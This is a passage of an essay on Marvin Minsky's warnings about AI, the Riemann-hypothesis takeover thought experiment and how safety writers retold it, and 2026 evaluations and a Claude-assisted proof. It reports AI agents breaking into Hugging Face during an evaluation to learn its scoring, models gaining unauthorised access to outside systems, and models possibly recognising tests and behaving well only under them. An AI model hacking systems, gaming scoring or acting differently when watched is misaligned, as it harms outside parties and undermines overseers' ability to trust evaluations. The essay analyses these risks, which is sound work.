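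### What testing has found

Minsky was right that developers would test their machines. In June 2026 METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks before the model's release. Companies sometimes act on what they find, as Minsky expected sensible people to do. In August, OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal evaluations found significant progress in coding and cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

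METR could not establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could solve, and METR would have needed more hard tasks to find the limit. It judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic. The problem remained in November, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

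It is harder still to find out what a machine would do with its abilities if it had the chance. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is difficult to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

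Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous, and a test catches nine out of ten dangerous models and passes every safe one. A model that passes then has only about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models that the test would have caught recognise the test and behave well, that chance rises to about 6%. If they all do, the chance is still 10%, the same as before the test.

Tests are not always harmless, either. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, in an attack lasting several days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), their main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored. Minsky had assumed that the danger would begin when people installed a machine on a large scale, but this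 harm came during testing. The incident was far less serious than a takeover of the planet, and it revealed a problem that OpenAI could then work on. Cotra reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed part of their training to improve safety after a series of such incidents.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In each case the model had information that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected it to the real internet. The cases are therefore better evidence of how hard it is to isolate a test from the internet than of what the models wanted.

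They also show how easily a company can overlook what happened in a test, and a test protects people only if somebody notices the result in time. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The fourth, from January, came to light only in August, among transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, which is reassuring.

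METR also examined Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that their developers did not intend, was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They relied much less on safeguards or on training meant to make the models behave well. They worked only from the company's internal report and call their review relatively lightweight. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

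Finding no warning signs is weak evidence of safety if the checks might have missed them, but there was another reason to think the risk was low. The models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR reached a similar verdict on the danger that AI would speed up its own development. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Limited capability is a good reason for confidence while it lasts, but it could not apply to the machines Minsky hoped for in 1994, which were supposed to surpass us.

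## How AI safety writers have used Minsky's remarks

AI safety writers have used Minsky's warnings much more than his hopes, and the warning they have reworked most is the Riemann story. The earliest firmly dated version is in Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a book-length plan for building machines that benefit people. In that version, somebody asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis. The AI turns all the matter in the solar system into *computronium*, hypothetical matter arranged to do as much computing as possible, and exterminates humanity in the process.

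Yudkowsky names Minsky in the glossary, not in the section that discusses the story. He recalls first hearing this version from Minsky, in slightly different words. This is better evidence than the sentence in Russell and Norvig's textbook, because Yudkowsky says how he learned the story. It also makes it more likely that Minsky himself used the Riemann hypothesis as an example. But it is one person's memory, with no date or place, and some who retold the story later say only that the idea possibly came from Minsky.

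Drexler wrote a one-sentence endorsement of Yudkowsky's book, so he probably knew the story long before he recorded his own recollection in 2015. But he remembered chess and the universe rather than the book's Riemann hypothesis and solar system, which suggests that he didn't borrow his version from the book.

### From a blunder to a bad goal

Yudkowsky calls this error a "subgoal stomp", in which a machine pursues a subgoal in a way that defeats the final goal it was meant to serve. In his example, someone asks for a proof from a machine meant to carry out people's requests. Converting the solar system into computers produces the proof but kills the person who wanted it. He compares this to putting your shoes on before your socks.

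A machine can cause this result because it does not look far enough ahead, or does not have enough knowledge, to predict what its plan would do to people. Yudkowsky proposes checks that take little computing and identify when a plan needs closer analysis. If an action affects a huge number of grams of matter, for example, the machine should spend a lot of computing on predicting the consequences. He also expects these mistakes to become rarer as machines become more intelligent, and he expects laboratories to see many harmless ones first. For that reason, he writes, "we won't be blindsided by a Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe".

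The check on matter would stop a machine that was about to dismantle Jupiter, but not one that was about to break into a data centre, since breaking in moves hardly any matter. Like a list of penalties, the check covers only the kinds of harm that designers think of in advance.

The catastrophe could also happen if somebody makes the proof the machine's final goal, perhaps its only one. Yudkowsky thinks this would take "sheer gibbering stupidity". People want a proof for the sake of other goals, and not badly enough to kill six billion people for it. A designer who gives the machine only the task leaves out both facts. Yudkowsky would have designers also give the machine the understanding behind the request, so that it treats the proof as a subgoal, as people do.

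He points out that the story horrifies an audience only because its members already know that the machine's behaviour is unfriendly. He suggests that designers might not have to compromise if a machine could fully understand what the audience understands. But a machine could predict exactly what would horrify people and still be indifferent to it, so designers would also have to make it care. Yudkowsky plans to build that concern into the machine's final goal, which is the hard part.

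Yudkowsky is dismissive of people who want to control a machine by giving it a single fixed task. He advises, "Build minds, not tools." Drexler later recommended something close to the opposite, a theorem prover with no lasting goals and little knowledge of the world. They disagree less than it seems, because Yudkowsky objects to a narrow goal in a machine with broad abilities, and Drexler would narrow the abilities as well.

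*Creating Friendly AI* also contains an early statement of instrumental convergence, seven years before Omohundro's paper. Yudkowsky thinks that converting the whole solar system would serve most goals that benefit from massive computing power. He does not think this dooms his project, because he believes a subgoal that serves most goals has no special power to override whatever else a machine values.

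Bostrom's version, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), is very similar. As Williams (2026) summarises it in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, a machine has to prove the hypothesis and transforms the solar system into computronium to get as much computing power as possible. Bostrom classes this as infrastructure profusion, the same failure as that of the machine that never stops checking its ten paperclips. The machine predicts the consequences correctly, but its goal gives it no reason to avoid them. More intelligence would help with the failure of foresight that Yudkowsky described, but it would make Bostrom's machine more dangerous, because the machine would be better at achieving its goal.

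| Version | Task | What the machine takes | Connection with Minsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Solve the Riemann hypothesis | The solar system | Recalls hearing it from him |
| Russell and Norvig, 2009 | Solve the Riemann hypothesis | Earth's resources | Credit him, without a reference |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Prove the Riemann hypothesis | The solar system | Williams, retelling it, names only Bostrom |
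| Drexler, 2015, recalling about 1990 | Play perfect chess | The universe's resources | Recalls a conversation with him |

Drexler's version is the largest in scale and describes the earliest conversation, so the story did not simply grow in the retelling. The reasoning about goals is the same at either scale, but the scale affects what happens to people. A machine that took over Earth's computers and power stations might leave people alive and much poorer, whereas one that used all the matter in the solar system would have to use their bodies too.

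### A founder as a witness

Other writers cite Minsky mainly because he was a founder of AI. Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, has collected some of Minsky's warnings from the 1980s and 1990s to show that a founder of the field had raised the subject early. In a timeline of early thinking about AI risk, Muehlhauser (2012) also lists Minsky's afterword to *True Names* among works on perverse instantiation, Bostrom's term for a machine satisfying the wording of a goal in a way that nobody intended.

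Minsky's afterword warns about servants that misread our wishes, while the Riemann story is an example of infrastructure profusion. The warning most people associate with Minsky therefore illustrates a different danger from the warnings he published, and readers who know only the story will miss his more original point about self-deception.

The timeline also shows that Williamson described perverse instantiation before Minsky did. Its main example is Williamson's story about over-protective robots, published 37 years before the afterword, and Minsky appears after it in a list of further reading. A critic can dismiss a novelist as someone who needs a plot, as McCarthy more or less did, but Minsky is harder to dismiss because he founded one of the field's main laboratories.

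*Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, an MIT Technology Review reply to the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, also lists Minsky with Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good among the prominent figures who had pointed to the risks. It argues that one can take a long-term risk seriously without believing that superintelligence is imminent.

Citing Minsky is an effective answer to the charge that worry about losing control of machines is new, or that only outsiders have it. He had written about it by 1966, and nobody could call him an outsider. His warnings are also more credible than most because he wanted intelligent machines and so had little reason to exaggerate their dangers.

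But a list of names cannot show how likely any of these people thought disaster was. Minsky never gave a probability for the accidents he warned about. A collection of his warnings leaves out his late remark about testing, which Etzioni could just as fairly have quoted, and his 1994 essay on robots as our children. Readers could easily conclude that he wanted the field to slow down, but nothing he published supports that.

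Minsky's warnings are just as useful as arguments whatever he felt about the future, because his feelings don't affect whether a powerful servant can misread a wish. But writers who also rely on his authority should report his whole opinion.

### The proof of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities of Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematics library, certified the proof as correct. Volunteers had confirmed that the code compiled and proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checking programs had accepted the proof. Rubinstein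 (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that his own checks of all 175,187 files also found no errors.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's announcement, which describes how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge had the two of them combine two ideas that already worked in a simplified setting, and he steered them to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there Claude did more and more, and "far outpaced" him near the end. For example, it suggested how long a crucial chain of constructions should be, which Alpöge thought would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

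This is Alpöge's own account, and it gives Claude generous credit. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, puts more emphasis on the human's role, noting that this result, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required an expert guide. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, relays a similar contrast between Alpöge's months of guided work and the results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

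Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing the proof took, as Grey Enlightenment points out in *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026). Binder (2026) says in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that Alpöge worked with internal Claude models. For a rough comparison, TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing to solve Navier–Stokes, another famous problem, in September. A large company could pay even a hundred times as much.

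### A canary in the coal mine

Yudkowsky reacted with alarm. In the statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Yudkowsky calls the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance, over three decades, as the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, so the uranium is not immediately deadly, but the same process may soon produce material that is.

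The Riemann story gives little support to the first of these claims. In Yudkowsky's 2001 version, somebody gives a machine the job of solving the hypothesis, and the danger comes from the machine's power to rearrange the solar system. The story does not imply that any machine able to find a proof would have that power. It would work just as well with another job that needs a lot of computing, such as playing perfect chess. Other people may well have named the proof as a warning sign, but nobody reports that Minsky did.

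Yudkowsky's argument about the process is stronger, and it doesn't depend on who predicted what. A proof checker can establish whether a proof is valid, so developers can let a system make many attempts and learn from the ones that pass. Yudkowsky expects this to make AI very good at anything people can definitively test. That includes much of AI research, since developers can measure whether a new training method is faster or a new model scores higher. If he is right, the methods behind the proof could help AI systems improve their successors.

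Williams takes this possibility seriously but suggests that the intelligence that proved the hypothesis might not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. We could have machines that solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. That limit would make it harder for a machine to take over the planet, because it would need to deal with people, supply chains and many surprises. It is less reassuring about Yudkowsky's worry, because Williams says the machines may be good at coding, which makes up much of both AI research and breaking into other people's computers.

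The proof came sooner than forecasters had expected. According to Mowshowitz, the forecast on the site Metaculus was in the 2040s in July and still around 2035 shortly before the announcement. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050. People who count on many years of warning before AI reaches some dangerous ability should be less confident than they were, although being wrong about a date in mathematics does not make anyone wrong about catastrophe.

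### What the proof tests

Anthropic supplied enough computing to settle the Riemann hypothesis, so the task did not require seizing more. A machine that tried its own computers first, as even a ruthless one sensibly might, could have finished there. Before November, someone could have defended the Riemann story by supposing that the problem was too hard for any computers the machine's owners would provide.

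The event is also a mild example of how a bare request can leave out part of what people want. Mathematicians wanted a proof partly to understand why the hypothesis is true, but the first one they received was one that computers could check but people could not read. Alpöge had tried an AI-written version in ordinary language, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and TechSpot quotes him as calling it a "travesty of 'slop.'" Since people were still in charge, they could ask for something better. Rubinstein reports that on 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a proof of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length.

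Volunteers did a little of the extra checking that Bostrom worries about. One run put the shortened proof through six checking programs on the university's computers and ended after five hours.

The proof provides little evidence for or against the thought experiment. The thought experiment is about a machine with only one goal, and Claude did not work alone. Alpöge chose the direction, worked alongside Claude for months and decided what to publish.

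An attempt from earlier in 2026 comes a little closer, because Claude was asked to settle the hypothesis itself and got stuck. In August, Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that Claude had failed but had made significant progress on a related problem. Anthropic describes that progress as an unintended by-product of the request. Claude offered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check the findings. This is how one would want a stuck machine to behave, but it is a single case, told by the company that makes the model, and Claude does not care only about the Riemann hypothesis. A machine that did would have valued a partial result only as a step toward the proof, and would have had no reason to stop there.
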